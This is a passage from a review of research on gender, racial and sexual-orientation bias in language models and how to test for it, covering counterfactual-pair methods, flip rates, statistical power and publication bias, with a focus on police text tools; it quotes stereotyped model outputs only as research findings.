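Developers use post-training to remove the open prejudice that a model learns in pretraining, and by the most obvious tests they succeed. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 three standard tests. One asks questions about people from different groups without giving enough information to answer them, and GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. In the other two, it wrote about the groups in a similar tone and made similar decisions about them. On this evidence, the third claim, that prejudice survives post-training, looks false.

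Those tests mostly detect overt stereotypes, which appear when a prompt names a group. Covert stereotypes appear when the text only hints at the group, for example through a speaker's dialect. Tests for covert stereotypes still find racial prejudice in post-trained models, though some of the most striking results have simpler explanations. When a hiring task states a candidate's sex or race, many models now favour women and Black people. Researchers have studied homophobia much less, so the claim that models are homophobic is hard to judge.

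### Sexism

The first well-known results came from GPT-2, which had no post-training. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (2019), Sheng and colleagues had it complete sentences about people from different groups. In their examples, it wrote that a Black man was a pimp, that a white man was a police officer and a judge, and that a gay person loved dancing and took drugs.

Five years later a UNESCO study tested GPT-2 again, alongside GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Workplace Insight's *UNESCO study reveals evidence of regressive stereotypes in LLMs* (2024) reports that one of the models described women in domestic roles four times as often as men. The models linked women with words like "home" and "children", and male names with "business" and "salary". Because GPT-2 had no post-training, the study is better evidence of the bias models learn from text than of the bias that remains after post-training.

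Reference letters are a better test, because a letter is a routine document about a particular person. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023) first analysed 120 letters that ChatGPT wrote from little more than a name, sex, age and occupation. "Agentic" words, which are about leading and taking charge, had higher odds of appearing in letters for men than in letters for women, with a ratio of 1.18, where 1 would mean no difference. Personal words leaned towards women, with a ratio of 0.84.

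Their second experiment is closer to police work because it gave the model source material. They made male and female versions of Wikipedia biographies and asked for a letter based on each, which produced 6,028 usable letters from ChatGPT and 4,228 from Alpaca, a smaller open model. The letters for men contained more agentic sentences, although the careers were the same in both versions. In one pair, the letters described the man as "a true original, unafraid to speak his mind" and said the woman "takes pride in her work" and collaborates well.

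The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Its size is harder to judge, because Wan and colleagues report test statistics rather than the share of agentic sentences, and with thousands of letters even a small gap would be statistically significant. They also found that in ChatGPT's letters for women, sentences that the biography didn't support were less agentic than the letters as a whole. This fits the idea that source material limits bias. For a police tool, it suggests checking most closely whatever the draft adds to the transcript.

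Gender stereotypes can also work against men. *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (Prama, Fudolig and colleagues, 2026) used 475 posts from a Reddit relationship advice forum. A program rewrote each post in four versions, one for each combination of male or female victim and male or female abuser. Four models then classified each version as describing partner violence or not. The table gives the percentage of posts they classified as partner violence.

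| Victim and abuser | GPT | Grok 3 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman abused by a man | 16.2% | 19.7% | 31.1% |
| Man abused by a woman | 12.2% | 16.4% | 30.6% |
| Man abused by a man | 17.1% | 19.9% | 36.3% |
| Woman abused by a woman | 14.8% | 16.1% | 40.1% |

The table leaves out the fourth model, Gemini 3, because its published figures for the two same-sex pairings are identical on all ten questions, which looks like a copying error.

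GPT recognised partner violence in about 77 of the posts when a man abused a woman, and in about 58 when a woman abused a man in the same way. Grok had a similar gap, and Llama and Gemini had very small ones. Prama and colleagues had no expert judgments to compare the answers with, so it's unknown which figure is more accurate. Automatically swapping the genders may also have left odd details, such as a pregnant husband. This is still one of the few tests on fairly recent models that resembles something police do, and the gap fits the stereotype of a male abuser. The researchers attributed the gap to online training data, but they didn't test that explanation.

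There is a weaker hint of similar bias in family law. In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, how divorcing Czech parents should divide their time with a child. Some proposals seemed to depend on the parents' sex, though the researchers call their evidence exploratory.

### Racism

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tests language models for racism without mentioning race. It uses 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standardized American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The researchers put each version into a sentence such as *A person who says "…" tends to be* and measured the probability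 that a model gave to words like "lazy" or "intelligent" coming next.

They call the method matched guise probing, after an older experiment in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. For any word *w*, the association score is:

score(*w*) = average over all pairs of ln(*P*(*w* after the African American English version) / *P*(*w* after the Standardized American English version))

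If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.004 after the first version and 0.002 after the second, that pair contributes ln(2), or about 0.69. A positive average means the model links the word more with African American English, and zero means dialect makes no difference. Because people who speak differently often talk about different things, the researchers also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects and found similar results.

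"AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect" tested which stereotypes language models link with African American English. It covered twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and used adjectives from a series of studies of Americans' racial stereotypes that began in 1933. The words GPT-4 linked most strongly with the dialect were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named African Americans instead, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Across the models, the covert stereotypes, those linked with the dialect, were more negative than any that the studies of Americans had recorded, and were closest to those recorded in 1933.

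Hofmann and colleagues tested whether a general bias against dialects or against departures from standard English could explain the results, and found that neither could. Individual features of African American English, such as "finna" for "about to", were enough to trigger the stereotypes.

#### Jobs, convictions and death sentences

The researchers then tested whether these associations affect decisions by having the models match speakers to 84 occupations. The jobs most closely linked with African American English included cook, soldier and guard, while the least closely linked, such as professor and economist, mostly require a degree. How closely a job was linked with the dialect accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige between jobs.

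For the criminal cases, the researchers invented trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. In the first experiment, the defendant was accused of an unspecified crime, and the researchers counted how often a model gave a higher probability to conviction than to acquittal. In the second, the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the model chose between a life sentence and the death penalty.

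| Outcome | African American English | Standardized American English |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Death sentence | 27.7% | 22.8% |

In relative terms, the models convicted speakers of African American English about a tenth more often and sentenced them to death about a fifth more often. No court or police force would decide a case from a tweet about bad dreams, and most of the models were already old in 2024. The prompts contained no relevant evidence, so the models could only judge the style of the tweet. We therefore can't use the figures to predict the gap in a case with a full file, but they show that dialect alone can change a model's decision about guilt. Tools that summarise police interviews have to process dialect routinely, because the transcripts are full of it.

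#### What human feedback changed

Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with its successor, GPT-3.5. OpenAI trained only GPT-3.5 with human feedback, the kind of post-training in which people rate a model's answers. The table shows how favourable each model's top five adjectives were, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
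|---|---|---|
| African Americans named | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| African American English only | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback, the overt stereotypes went from slightly negative to clearly positive, while the covert ones changed so little that the difference could easily be chance. The researchers attribute this to the people who rate answers, who recognise open racism and mark it down but don't notice prejudice about a way of speaking. The comparison is imperfect because the two models also differ in other ways. But the main finding doesn't depend on it, since GPT-4 was also trained with human feedback and showed the same gap between overt and covert stereotypes.

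#### Newer models

The covert stereotypes persisted in at least the next generation of models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) gave the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, all released in 2024, and asked for ratings from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. When the models rated each tweet separately, they gave the standard version better scores on every trait. Nearly all the differences were statistically significant, but most were small or moderate. The largest were for being articulate, incoherent or unsophisticated, the traits closest to a judgment about language itself. The difference for determination was negligible.

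The differences grew when the models were given both versions side by side. DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes rose by 52% on average, and most became large. An officer could easily set up the same kind of comparison by asking a tool to compare two witnesses' accounts of a fight.

Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in made the side-by-side bias worse for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding by Hofmann and colleagues that naming African Americans produced praise, because naming a dialect is different from naming a group of people. A model could say only good things about African Americans and still score a tweet labelled as African American English as less articulate. Kondapally and colleagues also trained Llama to give both versions the same score, which reduced the gap on some traits and widened it on others.

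Nobody seems to have repeated the conviction and death-sentence experiments on current models. Researchers have found the covert stereotypes again, in weaker form, in models about a generation behind the best now available.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, support the idea that post-training mainly changes how models respond when a group is named. They asked Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 to complete sentences on sensitive subjects such as race and religion. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be a Black man. When the request was in African American English instead, refusals fell almost to zero, and the answers were less sanitised. However, the researchers wrote the dialect prompt, which begins "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", and few people would type that to an assistant. The result therefore shows how the models react to strong markers of dialect, and may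 not apply to the way most speakers write.

#### Word associations

Bai and colleagues looked for covert stereotypes with a version of the implicit association test. They gave a model a list of good and bad words and asked it to write either "black" or "white" beside each. The score adds the share of good words that got "white" to the share of bad words that got "black", then subtracts 1. A model that chose at random would average 0, and the maximum is 1. In one published answer, GPT-4 scored 1 by putting "white" beside all eight good words, including "joyful", and "black" beside all eight bad ones, including "agony".

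Researchers used word associations to test eight post-trained models for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found bias on 19. They also had the models make decisions, such as which of two people should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial one. GPT-4 more often recommended the secretarial job to the candidate with a Black name. The bias was weaker in decisions than in word associations, so a high association score may not predict unfair treatment.

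The racial result also has a less alarming explanation, which is that English has long used the colours black and white to mean bad and good. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) used a similar test to compare Llama 3 before and after post-training. The share of answers linking "black" with something negative rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. But when the researchers replaced the two words with typically Black and white names, the figure for the post-trained model was 38.5%, which is a slight lean the other way, since 50% would be neutral.

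Sun and colleagues conclude that post-training makes the model treat "black" as a colour, so anything it has learned about avoiding racism has no effect. When they altered the internal numbers of a smaller Llama 3 so that it processed the words as races, the biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. That supports their explanation, but it also means that part of the original score had little to do with people. In a police file, "a Black male, aged 19" clearly refers to race, so the word test probably overstates the danger for police records. The dialect studies don't have this problem.

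Many newer models can write out intermediate steps before answering, which developers call reasoning, and this can reduce bias in some of them. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the association test on fifteen stereotypes. Switching reasoning on cut Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.59 to 0.18 but made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13 and its non-reasoning GPT-4.1 scored 0.41, although these are separate models, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. Two forces could therefore buy tools built on similar models and find quite different levels of bias, depending on the developer and on a setting officers may never see.

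#### Black girls

Adultification bias is the tendency to treat Black girls as older, less innocent and more responsible for their actions than white girls of the same age. It would matter in police work because a suspect's maturity can affect the decision to charge. In *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, Castleman and Korolova (2025) asked four models to invent profiles of two girls misbehaving at school, one with a typically Black name and one with a typically white name, and to assign suspension or detention based on the profiles.

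GPT-4o's suspension rate was 16 percentage points higher for the Black girls, equivalent to a split of 58% of suspensions for them and 42% for the white girls. The gap was 14 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 9 for Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-3.5 had no clear gap. In an example from the larger Llama, 16-year-old Erin talks back to teachers and is struggling with her parents' divorce, while 17-year-old Latasha has been in a fight that damaged property and shows no remorse. The model made up these details from little more than two names, and they make suspending Latasha seem reasonable.

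The same study included a crime scenario in which one girl had committed a minor offence and the other had been wrongly accused. None of the four models made the Black girl the culprit significantly more often. Castleman and Korolova suggest that developers have worked harder on bias in criminal contexts because regulators pay attention to it. This is only a guess, but if they are right, results from school and office scenarios may overstate the bias in models' answers to explicit questions about guilt. There would be less reason to expect low bias in how a model describes a girl's attitude, which is where the descriptions of Erin and Latasha began to differ.

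### When models favour the protected group

Castleman and Korolova also asked the models directly to rate how "defiant" or "mature" girls of each race are. Most rated Black girls higher than white girls on such traits, but GPT-4o rated Black girls lower on them and higher on traits like kindness. Researchers call this overcorrection, meaning that the model favours the group its developers were trying to protect.

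Most of the evidence comes from hiring. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested six models on three tasks and found that all 22 gender biases it detected favoured women, and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favoured the minority group. It suggested that overcorrection may be the cause and noted that a clean test would compare a model before and after post-training.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, had 29 models make hiring decisions about invented candidates for 177 occupations, and stated each candidate's sex, race and any disability. Post-trained models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but chose disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In ten models tested both before and after post-training, post-training made the advantages for women and Black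 candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates.

Those multiples are less dramatic than they sound, because before post-training the models hardly responded to anything in a candidate's profile, including qualifications. Post-training increased the effect of every qualification by between 235% and 352%, so much of the change in how the models treated race and sex may come from their starting to use the profile at all. But this can't explain why the effects favour women and Black people. Human employers in similar experiments gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white ones, so the models aren't copying the labour market.

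The penalty for disabled people may show how overcorrection happens. The training data for one of the models, Olmo 3, is public, so Wang and colleagues searched its safety examples for mentions of each group. Disability came up slightly less often than race or gender, and examples arguing for equal standing were 40% rarer for disability than for race. Post-training may mainly protect the groups its examples discuss.

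*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that most of the models it tested gave non-white candidates higher scores when a job advert used inclusive language, by up to 2.03 points for Gemma 3. But Mistral scored them 1.27 points lower than white candidates when the advert used coded language about fitting in.

Overcorrection comes from post-training rather than from web text, so it isn't inherited bias, but it is still unequal treatment. Some results on emergency dispatch also go against stereotype. A police file may well contain both kinds of racial cue, with the suspect's ethnicity on a form and their own words in a transcript. If a model favours people described as Black and penalises people who speak African American English, the two effects could partly cancel out in some cases but not in others. A test that changed only the ethnicity on the form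 would miss the penalty for dialect.

### Homophobia

Research on sexual orientation is much sparser, and most of it uses models that are small, old or both. One of the best-known tests, WinoQueer, pairs a stereotype about an LGBTQ person with the same sentence about someone who isn't. The score is the percentage of pairs in which a model gives the first sentence a higher probability, so 50% is neutral. *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (2026) ran a German translation on eight models and found averages of about 56% for gay people and 43% for lesbians. Scores varied widely between models. For transgender people, GPT-2 scored 11.8% and BLOOM-560m scored 96.2%. Neither model had the kind of post-training that assistants now get, so the results are weak evidence about the third claim. *WinoQueer-NL* (2026), which adapts the test to Dutch,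 notes that little work of this kind exists outside English.

*LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (Ostrow and Lopez, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of negative stereotypes in models that have had post-training. Ostrow and Lopez asked 97 people and three models, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 2, how society sees various groups. Both people and models tended to associate bisexual and nonbinary people with more negative traits. This result proves little, because the question was about society's views, and a model that reports a common prejudice has answered it correctly. But the models also described bisexual and nonbinary people more negatively in ordinary creative writing, with an emphasis on hardship. A model used to write a victim statement might similarly add suffering that the victim never mentioned.

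Sexual orientation was one of the few subjects on which Bai and colleagues found a bias in favour of the minority, with models linking gay people to positive words and preferring gay candidates. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o mini made 93% of invented men gay or bisexual when it had to give them a sexual orientation. That share is so far from reality that it probably reflects something about the prompt, but it still suggests that a model shouldn't guess anyone's sexuality for an official record.

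The partner-violence study is the only one of these that covers same-sex couples in something like a police scenario. All three models in the table recognised abuse of a man by another man more often than abuse of a man by a woman, and at least slightly more often than abuse of a woman by a man, so the study doesn't support the fear that models play down violence between men. GPT and Grok were less likely to recognise abuse by a woman than by a man, whether the victim was male or female, which looks more like a stereotype about women than one about lesbians. Llama, in sharp contrast, recognised abuse most often in female couples.

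Only 45 of the 475 original posts were about same-sex couples, so nearly all the "gay" versions were stories about straight couples with the pronouns and names changed. They can show how a model responds to two men in an otherwise familiar story, but few would include things that happen mainly to gay people, such as a partner threatening to tell the victim's family about his sexuality. A model may have seen less ordinary writing about such situations, since some web filters removed harmless pages about gay people along with the pornography. These studies haven't tested whether a model would identify that threat as abuse or leave it out of a summary as a private matter.

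## How to measure unequal treatment by a text tool

In many of the experiments described so far, researchers change who a text is about, keep everything else the same, and check whether the model's output changes. Testing the fourth claim, that inherited bias changes what models produce in police tasks, requires the same kind of experiment. A careless version can produce false evidence of bias or miss real bias.

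### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, gave the idea a precise form. A decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. In slightly simplified notation:

*P*(*Ŷ*(*a*, *U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = *P*(*Ŷ*(*b*, *U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

*A* is the person's group, which is in fact *a*. *X* is everything else recorded about them, and *U* is the unrecorded background causes. *Ŷ*(*b*, *U*) is what the program would decide about the same person if they had belonged to group *b*. The two probabilities must be equal for every possible decision *y* and every other group *b*.

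The definition covers the word for a person's group and also anything else about them that would differ if they belonged to another group. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. People of one race like red cars too, but don't drive any worse. An insurer that charges more for red cars fails the test even if it never looks at race, because the same driver would have been less likely to own a red car if they had been of another race.

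In a police file, the equivalent of the red car might be a record of three stop-and-searches. If police stop Black men more often, a Black man with that record might have been stopped only once if he were white, and a full counterfactual would have to remove the other two stops. Nobody knows which two, or what else in his life would have been different. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) makes the general objection that someone first has to choose which imaginary world to compare with the real one.

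Tests of text tools avoid the problem by using a weaker standard. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) requires only that a model give the same result when the identity words in a text are swapped. Changing "Black" to "white" leaves all three searches in the file, so the test can detect bias that the tool adds but not bias already in the record.

### Building and running the test

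Testers begin by making counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one text that differ only in a demographic cue (a detail, such as a name or pronoun, that signals someone's group). Young and Matthews (2026) used such pairs in *EQUITRIAGE* to test how language models rank emergency patients by urgency. In one pair, the patient is either Keisha, a 59-year-old woman with abdominal pain and rapid breathing, or DeShawn, a 59-year-old man with the same symptoms, pulse and blood pressure. Pairs can also come from longer documents, as in a study of English care records covered in the next section.

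The testers then run both versions through the tool, using the model, prompt and settings that officers would use, because the set-up can greatly affect the answers. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 24 set-ups of 17 models on cases of patients in pain. The share of answers that gave the same white male patients the higher of two opioid doses ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the set-up. Finding no unequal treatment in one set-up is therefore weak evidence about another.

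Next, the testers turn each output into a number. For a summary of a witness interview, this could be 1 if the summary leaves out the victim's injury and 0 if it doesn't, or a count of words like "aggressive". The paired gap is then:

paired gap = average over all pairs of (score of first version − score of second version)

Suppose there are 500 pairs, in which the victim is a man in one version and a woman in the other. The tool omits the injury only from the man's summary in 20 pairs, and only from the woman's in 8. It treats both alike in the other 472 pairs, so they don't affect the gap. The tool therefore omits the injury more often for men, by 12 in 500, or 2.4 percentage points. If each of the 28 uneven pairs were equally likely to disadvantage the man or the woman, a split at least as lopsided as 20 to 8 would occur about 4% of the time. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically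 significant when that figure is below 5%, so this gap is narrowly significant.

The last step is to run the same text twice and see how often the output changes, since models usually pick words partly at random. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, repeated identical medical cases ten times and found that a model's decision differed in 8.7% of comparisons. The figure was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution about a controlled drug, a decision for which the model had no criteria. Police tasks with vague instructions may be similarly unstable. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a model that was dropped before the bias tests because it gave fully consistent answers on only 3.72% of cases.

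Comparing against reruns of the same text may not be enough, because models also react to meaningless changes in wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead reworded a sentence in each question, it changed 14.1%. They also repeated an earlier experiment on how models triage patients. In 14 of 24 combinations of model, task and edit, the edit had a larger effect than rerunning the same text, but in 12 of those 14 its effect was not clearly larger than that of rewording. Rewording is a demanding baseline, because it may shift the meaning slightly and so make a real effect of gender harder to detect.

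### Instability and direction

A model is unstable if its output often changes when the cue changes. It has a directional bias if the changes leave one group worse off overall. Studies often report instability as if it were directional bias, although a model can have either without the other.

The share of pairs in which the output changes is called the flip rate, and it is a poor way to look for directional bias. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why for yes-or-no decisions:

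expected flip rate = average flip rate from rerunning each version + (difference in probability between the versions)²

Suppose a tool marks a suspect as high-risk with probability 0.5 if the file says he is white and 0.6 if it says he is Black. Two runs of the white version will disagree 50% of the time and two runs of the Black version 48%, for an average of 49%. A run of the white version and a run of the Black version will disagree 50% of the time. A tester who compares only these disagreement rates, 50% against 49%, will probably conclude that nothing is wrong, even though the tool marks Black suspects as high-risk ten percentage points more often.

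*EQUITRIAGE* has real examples of both. It covers 374,275 evaluations by five models under four prompts, using cases built from a Boston hospital's records. The models rated each patient from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The middle column below gives the flip rate when Young and Matthews removed the name, age and sex from both versions. That should have left two identical texts, so the rate in effect measures noise, though they don't present it that way.

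| Model | Flip rate, sex and name swapped | Flip rate, name, age and sex removed | Less urgent ratings for the woman, per one for the man, when swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

DeepSeek's flip rate was almost the same whether or not the two versions differed, so the flip rate showed little effect of the patient's sex. But the woman got the less urgent rating in about 8% of pairs and the man in about 4%. For chest pain, the woman got it in 91 pairs and the man in 10. Nemotron changed its answer far more often, but its changes went in each direction nearly equally often. Young and Matthews concluded that all five models were sensitive to gender because all had flip rates above 5%, a threshold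 they had set in advance. The middle column suggests that noise explains most of the flips for DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron.

In a follow-up outside the main count, Young and Matthews changed only the gender word and pronouns and kept the original name. Gemini-3-Flash changed 19.2% of its answers, with no lean towards either sex. The gender word may not be the cause, because replacing a name with another of the same sex and race changed 18.5% of answers, and removing the name and sex while keeping the age changed 18.0%. The new answers also came through a different online provider from the original answers they were compared with. That difference could account for much of all three figures, so both versions in a comparison need to go through the same system.

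Yang and colleagues found the opposite pattern, a consistent shift in one direction with almost no changed answers. They had Qwen3-32B decide whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Rewriting a biography to be about a woman consistently moved the model towards "nurse", enough to lower a 50% chance of "professor" to about 38%. The model usually favoured one answer so strongly that this shift rarely changed it, and answers flipped only 0.7 percentage points more often than they did after simple rewording. In a police summary, a similar lean might affect only the unclear cases, where an officer most needs an accurate summary.

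Comparing real outcomes for men and women might not reveal the problem either. At each urgency rating DeepSeek gave, the shares of women and men later admitted to hospital differed by no more than 1.3 percentage points. A police force that checked its tool only this way could miss a directional bias that counterfactual pairs would show.

### How many reports a test needs

Suppose a drafting tool omits a key fact, such as a suspect's claim of self-defence, from 5% of reports about one group and 7% of reports about another. A small test would probably not detect the difference, but if a force writes 50,000 reports a year about the second group, the higher rate means 1,000 extra omissions a year.

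In the simplest test, a tester takes separate reports about each group and compares the two omission rates. The difference between the rates will vary by chance from one sample to the next, and the standard error measures by how much. The smallest difference that a test has an 80% chance of detecting is about 2.80 standard errors: 1.96 to reach statistical significance, plus 0.84 to get there four times out of five. Young and Matthews use the same rule in their pain study. For *n* reports per group:

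standard error = √[(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) / *n*]

Setting 2.80 standard errors equal to 0.02 gives an *n* of about 2,200 reports per group. With 300 per group, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points, nearly as large as the 2-point difference, and the chance of detecting that difference is only about 18%. A test with 300 per group would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the tool omitted the fact from about 11% of the second group's reports.

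Counterfactual pairs can considerably reduce the number of tests needed, because the two versions share everything apart from the group that affects whether the tool omits a fact. Suppose the tool omits the fact only from the first group's version in 2% of pairs and only from the second's in 4%. The gap is two percentage points, and about 1,170 pairs are enough to detect it. Pairing helps less when the tool's omissions are more random. If they were completely random within each group, the test would need about 2,200 pairs, and pairing would give no advantage.

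A test needs many different texts, even if each one is run many times. A thousand runs of one burglary statement show very precisely how the tool handles that statement, but not how it handles others. The pain study included a set of six cases. Even if all six had leaned the same way, chance alone would produce such a result 3% of the time, which is too often for it to remain significant after the study's corrections for making many comparisons. Most of the useful evidence therefore came from another 50 cases written by doctors.

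#### What "no significant difference" means

If the tool is fair, a test with 300 reports per group will find no significant difference 95% of the time. If the tool has the two-point bias described above, the test will still find none 82% of the time. A null result is therefore very weak evidence against a bias of that size. The same caution applies to Axon's test of Draft One, which found no significant bias.

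A test that finds no difference between groups can still rule out larger differences. If the tool omitted the fact from 6% of the reports in each group of 300, the 95% confidence interval for the difference (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) would run from about −4 to +4 percentage points, so a ten-point difference would be very unlikely.

To argue that a tool treats groups alike, testers should decide beforehand how large a gap would still be harmless, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. The pain study reported which gaps its data could rule out, although Young and Matthews added this kind of analysis only after a first draft. On the doctors' cases, the data ruled out racial or sex differences of more than about a quarter of a point on a ten-point pain scale, but that figure came from the results, not from a limit set in advance. The evidence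 about opioids was weaker because, for some comparisons, it could not rule out a difference of 16 percentage points in how often the models offered them. Both results count as "no significant difference" across the study as a whole, but the first is much more reassuring.

### Misleading scores, cues and counts

#### Biased scoring

Scoring the outputs can also introduce bias. Researchers often use a second language model as the judge, since reading thousands of summaries is slow. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) found that typos and informal spelling led such judges to label neutral answers as biased. Under all 25 kinds of noise it tested, false findings of bias were more common than missed cases. If one version of a police interview contains dialect spellings and the summary quotes them, the judge may report a difference in treatment that the summarising tool didn't create.

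Human judges have trouble too, because they often disagree about what counts as bias. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (Akhras, Antaki and colleagues, 2025), three specialist doctors graded GPT-4o's answers to 84 pairs of questions about dying patients. The doctors found bias in 15% of the pairs if two of the three had to agree, and in 57% if one was enough. Simple scores, such as whether a summary mentions a knife, avoid most of this disagreement but can't detect subtle changes in tone.

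#### Many comparisons

A tester who compares ten groups on twenty measures makes 200 comparisons. At a 5% significance threshold, about ten of them will come out as significant by chance even if the tool is perfectly fair. One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. This makes false alarms rare but real differences harder to detect.

The pain study made 1,386 comparisons, and 25 met the usual threshold for statistical significance. None remained significant after correction across the whole study. When Young and Matthews corrected separately within each group of seven related comparisons, six remained significant, and all six showed higher pain ratings or more opioid offers for Black patients than for white men. Whether the study found a racial difference therefore depends partly on which correction is used. A tester who reported those six without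 mentioning the other 1,380 could make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

#### Unrealistic or unrepresentative cues

The result of a bias test can depend on which cue signals a person's group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested this with 14.8 million requests for advice about health, pay and the law. They signalled race by name, dialect, the user's earlier conversations or a plain label. The kind of cue affected the models' answers more than the race it signalled. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 looked more favourable to Black users with some cues and less favourable with others.

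Some of the cues were also odd. The names came in a note reading "User name is Tyrone", and one of the dialect prompts began "I done had unexplained weight loss". Better cues for testing police tools are the ones in real files, such as names on forms and speech in transcripts, and each kind of cue needs its own test.

A single name can distort a test's results. In the pain study, Gemma 3 seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's, but nearly all of the difference came from one of the two white men's names, Greg Baker. The other patients scored on average 0.13 points higher than Greg but only 0.01 higher than Todd Walsh. If the test had used only Greg, the effect of one name would have looked like a difference between races.

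#### Cues that ought to matter

A tool's output should sometimes change when a person's demographic details change. A description of a suspect should include his sex, and a victim's sexuality is central to a report of a homophobic assault. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that adding a patient's demographic details changed 20.3% of answers to medical questions, but warned that such changes aren't automatically unfair, because the details can be medically relevant. Doctors in Akhras and colleagues' study thought that the answers should have been the same in 91% of cases, so a difference could be medically appropriate in the other 9%.

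A swap can also change what a text means. "Black power" and "white power" differ by one word but are slogans of very different movements. Testers therefore have to remove pairs where the cue matters to the task. They should preferably do this before they see any results, since afterwards it is tempting to explain away a gap as legitimate.

### Which results get published

*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 24 studies. Fifteen of the 16 that looked for gender bias reported it, and 10 of the 11 that looked for racial or ethnic bias reported that. These figures count studies that reported any bias, whatever its size, so they don't measure the chance that a given model is biased. Omar and colleagues also warn that researchers publish negative results less often.

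If 100 teams each test a tool that has no gender bias, about five will find a significant difference by chance. If all five publish, and only five of the other 95 do, half of the published studies will report bias in a fair tool. Chance alone is unlikely to explain why 15 of 16 studies found bias, and some of the biases were large and matched familiar stereotypes. But that proportion doesn't measure how common bias is in the tools people use.

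The review's search ended in July 2024, so it covers GPT-4 and older models. Some of the studies have little to do with medicine, including one on recommendation letters. Only eight of the 24 studies met all the quality criteria that applied to them, and the most common weakness was poor handling of other factors that could explain a difference.

Companies that test their own products have the opposite incentive, because a finding of bias could cost them sales. Registering a test publicly before running it helps with both problems, because outsiders can then see which results the testers never published and whether they changed their measures. Young and Matthews set most of their hypotheses for the triage study in advance, and they disclosed that they had revised one after seeing results from two models. They didn't register the pain study, and they describe its analyses as exploratory.

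## Summaries of official records and life histories

For summaries, the best evidence on the fourth claim, that inherited bias affects police tasks, comes from social workers' notes about older people who need care rather than from police records. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took real notes from a London council, made a male and a female version of each, and had four language models summarise both. One model tended to play down the women's health problems, while another treated men and women alike.

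### Care records from a London council

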